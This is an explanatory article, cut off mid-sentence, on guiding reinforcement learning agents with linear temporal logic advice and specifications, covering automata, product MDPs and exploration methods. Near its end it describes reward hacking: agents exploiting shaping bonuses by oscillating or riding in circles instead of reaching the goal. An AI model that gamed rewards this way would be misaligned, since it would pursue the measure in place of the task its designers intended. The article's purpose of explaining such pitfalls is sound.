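# Guiding reinforcement learning agents with temporal-logic advice and task specifications

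## What does a temporal-logic formula say, and how does a learning agent keep track of it?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how a sequence of situations unfolds. For example, writing "Get the key, then go to the door, and never step on a nail" in LTL gives it one exact meaning. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed using temporal logic to verify computer programs, especially concurrent ones such as operating systems, which ideally never halt and so have no final result to check.

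Researchers have since applied the language to reinforcement learning, in which programs (agents) learn how to act by trial and error. A formula can steer an agent's exploration, add to its reward or serve as its whole objective. Each use requires keeping track of how much of the formula the agent has fulfilled so far, usually with an automaton, a finite machine that reads the agent's history one step at a time.

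### Why the current state is not enough

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent in some state picks an action, then receives a new state and a numerical reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. A policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. The agent does not initially know the transition probabilities, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

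That assumption is awkward for instructions about order. In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues used a grid world with walls, nails, a key and a locked red door. The agent moves one square at a time. It loses 1 point for an ordinary action and 10 for stepping onto a nail. Reaching the red door with the key earns 1,000 points and ends the episode (one run from start to finish).

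Suppose there were no lock, and the state recorded only the agent's square. An agent that passes over the key on its way to the door ends in the same state as one that goes straight to the door, so a reward that depends only on the state is the same for both. Adding a reward at the key's square does not help, because the agent could collect it over and over and never leave. One fix is to add an entry to the state that records whether the agent has been to the key, but someone has to devise such an entry for every new instruction.

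A reward that depends on the history is non-Markovian. According to *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), writing such a reward function explicitly is cumbersome and unintuitive, even when only finitely many histories are rewarded. The paper instead uses a list of pairs, each with a formula and a number, and the agent receives the number whenever its history so far satisfies the formula.

### Syntax and truth

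LTL formulas are built from propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements about the current situation. The grid needs three propositions, key, door and nail, each true when the agent stands on a square of that type. A labelling function L assigns to each state s the set L(s) of propositions true there. On the key's square L(s) = {key}, and on an empty square L(s) = ∅. A run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … therefore produces the trace L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) …, and whether a formula is true depends only on this trace. A formula therefore can't refer to anything the labelling function omits, and labelling errors, a real danger once the agent sees the world through a camera, carry over to the formula's evaluation.

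The grammar is short. Write p for a proposition and φ, ψ for formulas:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

"Or" and "implies" are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way. For the temporal operators, let w be a trace and wᵢ the part of w that starts at position i, counting from 0.

- p is true on w if p belongs to the first set in w.
- X φ ("next") is true on w if φ is true on w₁.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true on w if there is some j ≥ 0 such that ψ is true on wⱼ and φ is true on wᵢ for every i < j.
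- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ, so φ has to be true on wⱼ for some j ≥ 0.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, so φ has to be true on wⱼ for every j ≥ 0.

The present counts as part of the future, so F key is already true when the agent is standing on the key. U requires its second condition to hold eventually, so ¬door U key is false if the agent never reaches the key, even if it always avoids the door.

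The instruction about the key, the door and the nails becomes

F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail.

F door is true when the agent reaches the door now or later. X F door starts from the next step instead, so the agent must be at the door at some point after the present. F(key ∧ X F door) therefore requires the agent to be at the key at some step and at the door at a later one. Without the X, a single visit to a square holding both key and door would satisfy the formula. G ¬nail rules out nails for the whole trace, including the time after the agent reaches the door.

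An agent that touches the door, goes back for the key and returns to the door also satisfies the formula, though the person giving the instruction may not have meant to allow this. (In the original grid, the lock prevents this sequence.) The English sentence doesn't specify whether the early visit is allowed. To forbid it, the person has to add ¬door U key to the formula.

LTL has no numbers, so some simple requests need long formulas. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the example "a holds for 100 steps", which takes a conjunction of 100 terms: a, X a, X X a and so on.

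### Finite traces, infinite traces and what a prefix can settle

Standard LTL applies to infinite traces, but most agents learn in episodes that end. One remedy is to extend a terminating run to an infinite one by repeating a dummy state forever, as Manna and Pnueli (1990) do in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*. The other is to change the logic so that it applies directly to finite traces, which gives a variant called LTLf. Toro Icarte and colleagues take the second approach and evaluate their formulas on the states of one episode.

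The choice between finite and infinite traces affects both when a formula can be judged and what it means. In a 40-step episode, G ¬nail is settled as true or false by step 40, but on an infinite trace no finite number of nail-free steps can establish that it is true. On an infinite trace, G F a means that a keeps recurring, and F G a means that from some point on a always holds. On a finite trace, both are true exactly when a holds at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi warn in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that LTLf is less expressive than it looks at first sight, and the loss of this distinction is a good example.

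Manna and Pnueli sort properties of infinite traces by how often a "good thing" must happen. In the table, the pole, car and pendulum are standard control exercises that Yang and colleagues expressed in LTL, and the coloured regions come from a test environment in *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024).

| Class | The good thing happens | Example | What finitely many steps can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
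| Safety | always | G ¬nail; G up (keep the pole upright) | violation |
| Co-safe, or guarantee | at least once | F key; F goal (get the car to its goal) | satisfaction |
| Recurrence | infinitely often | G F blue ∧ G F green (keep visiting both regions) | in general, neither |
| Persistence | continuously from some point on | F G up (swing the pendulum up and hold it there) | in general, neither |

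The last column uses two definitions from Kupferman and Vardi's *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2010). A finite trace is a bad prefix for a formula if no infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation does. A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and a co-safe formula if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. For example, the bad prefixes of G ¬nail are the finite traces that contain a nail, and the good prefixes of F key are those that contain the key. Negating a safety formula gives a co-safe formula, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues stress the resulting asymmetry in F goal: one visit to the goal proves it true, but showing it false can take the entire infinite trace.

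The running example joins a co-safe part to a safety part with ∧. On infinite traces, its bad prefixes are those in which the agent steps on a nail. It has no good prefixes, because an agent that has been to the key and the door could still step on a nail later. This cannot happen if the episode ends at the door.

A formula's syntax often shows whether it is co-safe or a safety formula. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives the rule. Once all negations are pushed down to the propositions, a formula is co-safe if its only temporal operators are F, U and X, and it is a safety formula if they are only G and X. (Each list also includes a few rarer operators.) The rule does not catch every case, and bad prefixes can be hard to recognize. In Kupferman and Vardi's example, G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), a single step without p already violates the formula, but recognizing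 this requires noticing that the alternative needs q to be both true and false at the next step.

### The automaton for the key and the door

Every LTLf formula translates into a deterministic finite automaton, a standard result that *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also builds on. "Deterministic" means that the current automaton state and the next set of propositions fix the next automaton state. Four states are enough for the running example:

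- q₀, the start: the agent has not been to the key.
- q₁: it has been to the key, and the door is still to come.
- q₂: it has reached the door after the key. This is the accepting state.
- dead: it has stepped on a nail.

A nail moves the automaton from any state to the dead state, which it can't leave. If there is no nail, the key moves the automaton from q₀ to q₁ and the door moves it from q₁ to q₂. Otherwise, the state doesn't change. The automaton accepts an episode that ends in q₂.

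In an episode with the trace ∅, {key}, ∅, {door}, the first empty square leaves the automaton in q₀, the key takes it to q₁, the second empty square changes nothing, and the door takes it to q₂. The episode ends there and the automaton accepts.

On the sequence ∅, {key}, {nail}, {door}, the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ and then to dead, where it stays even after the agent reaches the door. An episode that stops after ∅, {key}, ∅ also fails, but it ends in q₁, where the agent could still have completed the task. Each automaton state corresponds to a formula for what remains to be done, which for q₁ is F door ∧ G ¬nail. Progression, which rewrites a formula step by step, would leave the same formula at that point.

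The trace with the nail can still be a good one under the grid's own rewards. Stepping on a nail loses 9 more points than an ordinary step, so without discounting, a shortcut across one nail that saves ten or more steps earns more than the clean route. Whether the agent should take the shortcut depends on how the formula is used. If the formula is advice, it guides learning but may be wrong, and the reward still determines which behaviour is best. The shortcut is a failure if the formula is a task specification, because the formula is then the objective.

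Toro Icarte and colleagues instead use two small nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at once. The automaton for the key and the door starts with the state set {u₀}. When the agent reaches the key, the set becomes {u₀, u₁}, because the automaton can now either move to u₁ or stay in u₀. The set stays the same until the agent reaches the door, when a transition to the accepting state u₂ becomes available. The automaton for the nails has no transition to follow when the agent steps on one, so its state set becomes empty, which they call a dead end. An episode satisfies the whole formula if both automata accept it.

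### The product MDP

An agent can use the automaton only if it observes the automaton's state along with the environment's. The product MDP therefore combines the two, so that each state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Under action a, (s, q) leads to (s′, q′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading L(s), and with probability 0 otherwise.

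Standing at the door in q₁ and standing at the door in q₀ are now different states, so they can have different rewards even though the reward depends only on the current pair. This restores the Markov property. Yang and colleagues point out that the best policy for an LTL objective is in general non-Markovian, so it has to take the history into account. In the product, a policy that looks only at the current pair is enough, because q records the part of the history that matters to the formula.

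Pairing each state with an automaton state makes the state space larger. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran one version of their example on a 25 × 50 grid. If the state is the agent's position, there are 1,250 states, and with four automaton states the product has at most 5,000 pairs. The product doesn't have to be constructed explicitly. Jackermeier and Abate's program instead stores the current automaton state and updates it from L(s) at each step. The automaton also doesn't depend on the map, so the same four states work for any grid with keys, doors and nails that has a labelling function.

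### Tasks that never end

The task "keep visiting the blue region and the green region" never ends, so there is no last step at which to check the automaton's state. A Büchi automaton has the same parts as a finite automaton, but it accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. The four-state automaton works unchanged under this rule, because it visits q₂ infinitely often exactly when the agent reaches the key, then the door, and never encounters a nail.

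Under this rule, unlike with ordinary reward, it doesn't matter how frequently a run visits accepting states. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares a policy that is certain to reach an accepting state every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, reaches one at every step and otherwise never does. The first policy is better because its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run makes the formula true, is 1, while the second policy's is only 0.5.

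Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula, however, and the classic example is F G a. Suppose one accepted exactly the traces that satisfy F G a. If it reads only steps where a is true, it must eventually visit an accepting state, because a trace where a is always true satisfies the formula. If it then reads one step where a is false, followed by more steps where a is true, it must eventually visit an accepting state again, because any trace that ends in unbroken a satisfies the formula. Repeating this second stage forever produces a trace that visits accepting states infinitely often even though a is false infinitely often, so the automaton accepts a trace that violates the formula, which contradicts the assumption.

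The past alone doesn't show whether a has become false for the last time. A nondeterministic automaton handles this by branching, so that one of its runs switches at the right moment to a part that requires a from then on. This works for checking a finished design, but a learning agent has to commit to one run as it goes, and Hahn and colleagues note that making the best choices in a general nondeterministic Büchi automaton requires access to future events. Rabin automata stay deterministic by using a more complicated rule for accepting runs. The rule uses pairs of transition sets, and for at least one pair, the run has to use the "good" transitions infinitely often and the "bad" ones only finitely often. Hahn and colleagues found that an earlier method, which assigned rewards and penalties directly according to this rule, may fail to find optimal policies.

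Limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs) are the compromise. Their states fall into two parts, one of which is deterministic, contains all the accepting states, and is never left once entered. The only free choice is when to jump into it. Jackermeier and Abate illustrate this with (F G a) ∨ F b, which means that either a holds forever from some point on or b happens at least once. The automaton begins in q₀. If b occurs, it moves to the accepting state q₁ and stays there. It can also jump from q₀ to another accepting state, q₂, without reading any input. From q₂ it accepts only if a is true at every step that follows.

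In the product MDP, the jump becomes one more action, which changes the automaton state but not the environment state. The agent learns when to jump the same way it learns everything else. If it jumps too early, the run fails the first time a is false after the jump, even if b occurs later. Jumping late does not lower the satisfaction probability. But if the agent never jumps and b never occurs, the automaton does not accept, even if a has always been true.

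For a suitable automaton, Hahn and colleagues express the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula as the highest probability of ending up in an accepting end component. This is a region of the product in which the agent can remain forever and where every run that remains is accepting.

Hahn and colleagues require LDBAs to meet mild restrictions on their form. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents automata that serve the same purpose without being limit-deterministic, so the LDBA format is not strictly necessary. LDBAs are still used, for example in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which adopts them after finding difficulties with both Rabin and general nondeterministic Büchi automata in reinforcement learning.

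### How large the automaton can get

The running example has a small automaton, but in the worst case, according to *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), a nondeterministic automaton is exponentially larger than the formula and a deterministic one doubly exponentially larger. Esparza and colleagues match the optimal bound for LDBAs, which is also double exponential. An actual automaton can be far smaller than such a bound. By a lemma of Esparza and colleagues, a formula with n subformulas, not counting conjunctions and disjunctions, can turn into at most 2^(2^n) different formulas as the trace unfolds. The key and door formula has seven such subformulas, so the limit is 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, but it needs only four states.

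Even ordinary requests can cause milder growth. The formula F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … ∧ F a₁₀ requires ten errands to be done in any order, and a deterministic automaton for it needs 2^10 = 1,024 states to track which are done. For this sort of reason, Toro Icarte and colleagues keep a set of small automata instead of one that could be very large. Ten two-state automata are easy to store, but their joint state can still take 1,024 values. On the 25 × 50 grid, a learner that kept a separate estimate for every combination of square and joint state would have 1.28 million estimates to learn.

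## How can a formula steer exploration and still let the agent overrule it?

Suppose in the grid with the key, the door and the nails, the shortest route that avoids the nails takes 30 actions and a shortcut across one nail takes 18. The last action earns 1,000 points either way. Without discounting, the route that avoids the nails earns 1,000 − 29 = 971 points and the shortcut earns 1,000 − 16 − 10 = 974. The shortcut is the best policy under the rewards, but it violates F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail. A person can use the formula as advice, as a constraint or as a task specification, and each use resolves this conflict differently.

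### Advice, constraint and task specification

| Use of the formula | What counts as best | Result in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | the highest reward | The agent tries clean routes first but ends up with the shortcut (974 points). |
| Constraint | the highest reward among policies that satisfy the formula | The agent takes the 30-action clean route (971 points). |
| Task specification | the highest satisfaction probability | Any clean route will do, whether it takes 30 actions or 300. The points don't matter. |

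The agent earns 3 fewer points with the constraint. That may be right, for example if nails damage the agent's wheels and the reward function leaves this out. But if the person only guessed that clean routes were better, and guessed wrong, the constraint stops the agent from correcting the mistake. Toro Icarte and colleagues prefer advice for this reason. They define advice as guidance that may describe suboptimal behaviour, fail to apply everywhere, or contain errors. A shield, which blocks actions that could violate the formula, can enforce a constraint even during learning, so the agent would never find out that the shortcut earns more reward.

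*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that has to learn where trash appears. A person advises G human_visible (always keep a human in view) so that the robot associates people with trash sooner. A robot that never violated this formula would probably let trash pile up in rooms without people.

### From a formula to a direction

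Maclin and Shavlik's earlier advice language recommended actions through if-then rules and loops. "Eventually get the key" names a situation instead, so the agent needs some idea of how to bring it about. Toro Icarte and colleagues supply this as a background knowledge function, h_B(s, a, ℓ). It estimates how many more actions the agent needs to make ℓ true after taking action a in state s, where ℓ is a proposition or its negation. Each object in their grid has its own proposition, and the estimate for the key is

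h_B(s, a, key) = |x_agent − x_key| + |y_agent − y_key| + Δ,

where Δ is −1 if a points toward the key and 1 otherwise. If the agent is three squares to the left of the key, the estimate for moving right is 2, even if there is a wall in the way. For a negation such as ¬nail₁, the estimate is 1 if the action would put the agent on that nail, and 0 otherwise.

Two rules extend the estimate, now called h, to compound formulas without temporal operators. For ψ ∨ χ, h is the minimum of the estimates for ψ and χ, because the agent can pick whichever option is closer. For ψ ∧ χ, h is the maximum. This is a rougher estimate, because two conditions that are each three steps away may take longer to bring about together, or may be impossible to combine.

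The temporal part comes from the two small automata, one for the key and the door and one for the nails. The agent tracks a set of current states for each and builds two formulas from the labels on their edges.

The guidance formula describes progress by joining the labels of all useful edges with "or". An edge from q to q′ is useful if q is not an accepting state and some path leads from q′ to an accepting state without passing through q. This excludes loops, which make no progress. In their 2018 talk, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the formula at the start of the episode as "at the key". Once the agent has been to the key, the edge labelled door is also useful, so the door is added to the formula.

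The warning formula is true if every automaton has at least one edge it can follow. The automaton for the key and the door can always stay in its current state, so the warning formula simplifies to ¬nail. If an action's estimate for the warning formula is not 0, the action goes into a set W of actions that probably lead to a dead end.

If the agent steps on a nail anyway, the state set of the nails automaton becomes empty, and the agent restores the previous set. The advice to avoid nails therefore stays in force after the first violation. The four-state automaton from the previous section would be less helpful here because it stays in its dead state after one nail, and all continuations from that state look equally bad.

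### One choice, with numbers

Suppose the agent is at (3, 3), the key is at (6, 5), and there is a nail at (4, 3), the square to the agent's right. The key is 3 + 2 = 5 squares away from the agent.

| Action | Estimate for the guidance formula (key) | Estimate for the warning formula (¬nail) | In W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 | yes |
| up | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 | no |
| left | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 | no |
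| down | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 | no |

Up is the best choice, since it is as promising as right and doesn't lead onto the nail.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use these estimates in R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment by counting what happens and then plans with that model. A transition here is a state-action pair, and it becomes known after the agent has tried it C times. Standard R-MAX assumes that every unknown transition yields the maximum reward, so in practice the agent heads for the closest unknown one. Their version changes only the destination. The agent goes to the reachable unknown transition outside W with the lowest guidance estimate, choosing the closest if several tie. If all the reachable unknown transitions are in W, it picks among those by the same rule.

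In the example, suppose that C = 1 and that the agent has not yet tried any of these moves. It goes up to (3, 4), where the key is 4 squares away and the moves right and up both have an estimate of 3. Both are better than any untried move left at (3, 3), so the agent tries one of them. If it hits a wall, it stays put, marks the transition as known and tries the next one. A wall that the distance estimate ignores therefore delays the agent by only about a step. The move onto the nail stays on the list, and the agent makes it once the reachable alternatives outside W have run out, so it can still discover the shortcut.

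The formula affects only exploration. The agent records the true rewards, and after a fixed number of training steps it computes the best policy for its model without using the formula.

### What the advice achieved

The first experiment used a 25 × 50 version of the grid, with 20 independent trials for each piece of advice. Every 100 training steps, Toro Icarte and colleagues evaluated the best policy the agent could compute from its current model. They compared unadvised R-MAX with several formulas, including F key, F(key ∧ X F door), a version of the second formula that added an instruction to avoid nails, and a deliberately misleading formula that sent the agent to every nail.

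Advised agents quickly found a policy that followed the advice, then slowly improved it until it was optimal. Worse advice led to worse early results, but even the agent with the misleading formula recovered.

Unadvised R-MAX started badly but reached an optimal policy sooner than agents advised to get the key, or to get the key and then go to the door. It always explores the nearest gap in its model, which is an efficient way to complete the model. An agent that heads for the key and the door leaves gaps behind and has to return to fill them. The advice that helps most in the first few thousand steps can therefore delay the final result, so whether it is worth using depends on how long the agent can train.

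Toro Icarte and colleagues also conclude from this experiment that even well-meant advice can hurt if an agent treats it as a hard constraint. The early policy under "get the key, then go to the door" satisfied the formula in the fewest possible steps but lost points on nails. The example better illustrates the risk of using a formula as a task specification. An optimal policy also gets the key and goes to the door, so imposing the formula as a constraint would not exclude that policy. But if the formula were the whole objective, the agent would have no reason to avoid nails.

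The second experiment was much harder and used ten random maps. Each map was a row of four 25 × 25 rooms, with doors between them and the red door at the far end. Each space had a 1/9 chance of being a nail, and the same chance of being a hole or a wall. Falling into a hole cost 1,000 points and ended the episode. Each room also had a key and three cookies worth 10 points each. There were five trials per map for each piece of advice.

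Without advice, R-MAX never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. Advice to get every key and then go to a door wasn't enough either, because the agent always fell into a hole before it reached its target. The distance estimate draws the agent toward the key as if the holes did not exist, and about one in eight non-wall squares is a hole. An agent that crosses 20 untried squares has roughly a 7% chance of missing every hole ((7/8)^20 ≈ 0.07), and each fall sends it back to the first room. Advice to avoid nails and holes did better, and combining it with the advice about keys and doors did best.

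This comparison measures the combined gain from the formula and the object coordinates, not the gain from the formula alone. The background knowledge function uses the coordinates of every object that the formula mentions, so an agent advised to avoid holes also knows where they are, while unadvised R-MAX has to find each one by falling in. A robot that had to locate the holes by camera might benefit less from the advice.

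### What the theorem guarantees

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment the algorithm converges to an optimal policy with enough training, whatever the advice. The agent learns exactly what a transition does by trying it once. Every episode ends after finitely many steps, and the agent keeps planning toward unknown transitions as long as it can reach any. The advice only changes the order in which it tries them, so it eventually knows all the reachable transitions and can then solve its model exactly.

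By the same argument, the guarantee of finding the optimum requires the agent to try every reachable transition, including those that lead into holes. A random four-room map has about 280 holes (2,500/9), and most can be entered from more than one side. Advice used this way delays accidents but doesn't prevent them, so it is a poor substitute for a constraint when a single accident is unacceptable.

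It is less clear whether the algorithm converges to a near-optimal policy in stochastic environments. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, stated that this is guaranteed. In the 2018 paper, they say only that they expect it and that it needs further investigation. The weaker statement is safer to rely on, and all the experiments in both versions used deterministic grids.

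The talk also includes a test in which actions randomly fail 20% of the time. This test uses a different algorithm, MBIE-EB, which favors rarely tried actions by adding a bonus of β/√n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. It also adds a constant to the guidance estimate of any action predicted to lead to a dead end. The agent again learned faster with good advice and recovered from the bad advice to visit every nail.

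In this variant, however, the advice changes the agent's value estimates. It replaces the estimated reward R̂ with α(−1) + (1 − α)R̂, where α is the weight of the advice. The reward for an ordinary step is still −1, but at α = 0.5 the reward for stepping on a nail is −5.5 instead of −10. The agent then prefers a shortcut across a nail that saves five steps, although it loses 4 points under the true rewards. Unless α shrinks during training, the agent can settle on the wrong policy. The convergence theorem applies only to the R-MAX version.

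### When the formula is the task

An agent can't overrule a formula that is its whole objective, but it can overrule a guess about how to satisfy that formula. Such guesses are useful because rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only for completing a long sequence may wander for thousands of episodes without receiving any reward.

*Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Kantaros, 2022) uses a formula to steer exploration in Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Q-learning agents commonly take the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. Kantaros keeps the 1 − ε chance of following the estimates but splits ε in two. The agent takes a random action with probability δ_e and a biased action, one likely to bring it closer to satisfying the formula, with probability δ_b.

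The automaton determines where the bias steers the agent. In the key and door example, the start state q₀ is two transitions away from the accepting state and q₁ is one away, so the agent in q₀ should aim for the key's square, which takes the automaton to q₁. Nails would take the automaton to the dead state, so the agent treats them as obstacles. It looks for a shortest path to the key on a map it builds from its own experience, rather than using supplied distances as in the advice experiments. Until it finds a path, the biased action is random.

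*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) refined how the agent chooses among equally short paths. In its example, a robot in a corridor is three steps from an exit on either side. The probabilities that its best action succeeds at each step are 0.51, 0.9 and 1 along one path, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 along the other. The biased action follows the first path because the product of its probabilities is higher (0.459 versus 0.324). The 2022 rule uses only the next step's probability, so it would have chosen the second path, where that probability is 0.9 rather than 0.51.

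The refined rule can still steer the robot badly. From another square, the robot can reach one exit in two steps with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or the other in four steps with certainty. The biased action moves the robot toward the closer exit because the rule favors shorter paths. The bias affects only exploration, so it need not spoil the final policy. As ε shrinks toward 0, the agent relies on its learned values, provided it still tries every action in every state often enough.

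Bias can make the agent much more likely to follow a useful path. Suppose the robot has eight actions, each of which works as intended at least 70% of the time. Three biased actions follow a given three-step path with probability at least 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, compared with about (1/8)³ ≈ 0.002 for three random actions. Kantaros and Wang prove that, under certain conditions, suitable values of δ_b and δ_e make the agent more likely to reach the next automaton state in the minimum number of steps. The conditions involve the true transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, and the result does not extend to the probability of eventually completing the task.

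In the 2022 experiments, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid trained for 1,000 episodes, and Kantaros averaged the results over five runs. One task was to reach a square and stay there while avoiding 17 obstacles. Another was to keep visiting six squares forever while avoiding a seventh. Three standard exploration methods earned no reward on either task. On the task with six squares, the agent with biased exploration began to earn rewards after a few tens of episodes.

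Kantaros and Wang then tried larger grids and three schedules for reducing the bias. Their first task was to visit certain squares, some of them in a fixed order, while avoiding obstacles. The table shows average satisfaction probabilities from five runs on the 50 × 50 grid. The first task used 100,000 training episodes.

| Exploration | Task with 17,500 product states | Task with 82,500 product states |
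|---|---|---|
| Standard methods without a learned model | close to 0 | below 0.05 |
| Mildest bias | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Moderate bias | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Strongest bias | no satisfactory policy | no satisfactory policy |

Kantaros and Wang attribute the failure in the last row to the agent pursuing one promising path so persistently that it leaves much of the product unexplored. On the 20 × 20 version of the first task, the mildest bias narrowly beat ordinary random exploration, which did slightly better than the other two schedules. Biased exploration therefore helps mainly when the product is large, and even then the user has to choose the amount of bias well.

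Precise knowledge of the environment seems to matter less. On the two smaller grids, Kantaros and Wang stopped updating the estimated transition probabilities after 30 or 100 episodes, and the results hardly changed. To choose the biased action, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the next square, and a rough estimate is often enough for that.

One weakness of the automaton distance is that it counts transitions and does not account for the map. If either one errand across a dangerous bridge or two errands nearby would satisfy the formula, the distance steers the agent towards the bridge.

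### Learning which automaton transitions are realistic

Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, estimate from experience how likely each automaton transition is. Their method, DRL², starts from an LDBA and a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. It treats the automaton as a small random process and gives each state b a value,

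V(b) = R(b) + γ(b) Σ K(b, b′) V(b′),

where K(b, b′) is the estimated probability that the next automaton state is b′. The reward R(b) is 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. The discount γ(b) is below 1 in accepting states and exactly 1 elsewhere, so the agent loses nothing by taking its time between them. A move from b to b′ earns an extra reward of γ(b′)V(b′) − V(b), which is a form of potential-based reward shaping.

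If K were estimated only by counting observed transitions, all the values and extra rewards would be 0 until the agent first reached an accepting state, which is when it most needs help. Bagatella and colleagues therefore start with the optimistic assumption that every transition the automaton allows from a given state is equally likely. This is a Dirichlet prior, which works like α imaginary observations shared equally among the allowed transitions. Real observations are then added to these.

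For example, the four-state automaton for the key and the door can stay in q₀, move to q₁ or move to the dead state, each with probability 1/3. From q₁, it can stay, move to q₂ or move to the dead state, again with probability 1/3 each. The dead state has value 0, so if q₂ has value v, then V(q₁) = v/2 and V(q₀) = v/4. Reaching the key therefore gives the agent a reward of v/4 before it has ever seen the door. Stepping on a nail gives a penalty of v/4 before the agent reaches the key and v/2 afterwards, and an ordinary step gives no reward.

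Now suppose that α = 1,000 and the agent steps on 1,000 nails from q₀ without finding the key. The tally for the key stays at 333, while the tally for nails rises from 333 to 1,333. The estimated chance of reaching the key before a nail falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and V(q₀) falls from v/4 to v/10. Reaching the key now earns 0.4v, and stepping on a nail loses only 0.1v. (This calculation uses average probabilities. DRL² averages the values over sampled versions of K, which makes little difference with a prior this strong.) The agent no longer assumes that the key is easy to reach, but the formula is still its objective.

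The scheme works only if failure is possible. If the automaton has no dead state, every state has the same value under this kind of discounting, and the extra rewards are zero until the agent reaches an accepting state. In that case, Bagatella and colleagues add an imaginary dead state, whose influence fades as real observations accumulate. In a separate test, they found that without this state the agent did no better on sequential tasks than one with no exploration aid.

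The grid experiments covered three kinds of task: reaching the end of a corridor without leaving it, visiting three to five zones in order, and cycling through two to four zones forever. They compared DRL² with plain Q-learning, with a bonus for rarely visited automaton states, and with LCER, a method that relabels past experience as if the automaton had been in a different state. Each curve averages 10 runs. The advantage of DRL² grew with longer corridors and longer sequences of zones. But LCER did just as well when the zones were close to the starting point, since the agent had little exploring to do.

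### Evidence from neural networks

The original advice experiments were tabular, meaning the agent kept a separate record for every state and action. Keeping such records is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. The R-MAX proof also relies on the agent trying every transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed advice for agents that learn without a model as future work.

In *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) combine biased, automaton-guided exploration with deep Q-learning. They replace the table of transition probabilities with a neural network that partially models the environment, and report significantly faster learning.

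Bagatella and colleagues tested DRL² with a neural learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on three simulated robots. The tasks included getting an arm to line up three blocks, a four-legged robot with 12 controllable joints to visit two zones in order, and a two-legged runner to do front flips forever. The results were noisier than on the grids. DRL² was competitive on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, the researchers wrote in the first version of the paper that it largely outperformed the alternatives, but in the reviewed version they wrote only that it is "likely to outperform them". These results are encouraging but modest evidence that a formula can guide exploration in complex robots.

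In both of these projects the formula is the task, so an agent that satisfies it has succeeded by definition, and this is not evidence about overruling a bad formula. A deep-learning counterpart of the "go to every nail" test would give a neural agent a separate reward and a misleading formula, and measure how long the bad advice holds it back. The cleaning robot is closer to this setting because its best policy may violate the advice. Its formula acts through extra reward, so how freely the agent can overrule it depends on how that reward is built.

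## How is a formula turned into extra reward, and what happens when the advice is wrong?

The simplest way to turn a formula into extra reward is to give the agent a bonus whenever the automaton gets closer to accepting. Suppose the door in the grid had no lock, so that reaching it earned 1,000 points with or without the key. Going straight there takes 10 actions and earns 1,000 − 9 = 991 points, while going via the key takes 16 actions and earns 985. The advice F(key ∧ X F door) is therefore wrong. But if the agent gets a 10-point bonus for reaching the key, the detour earns 995 points and becomes the best policy. More training won't correct this, because the bonus has changed the problem the agent is solving.

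Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly are worse. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a row of states with a goal worth 100 points at the right-hand end. Each move costs 1 point. If every move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a move right followed by a move left earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. The slides also cite a real 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point.

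### Potentials on automaton states

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward. Their remedy, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

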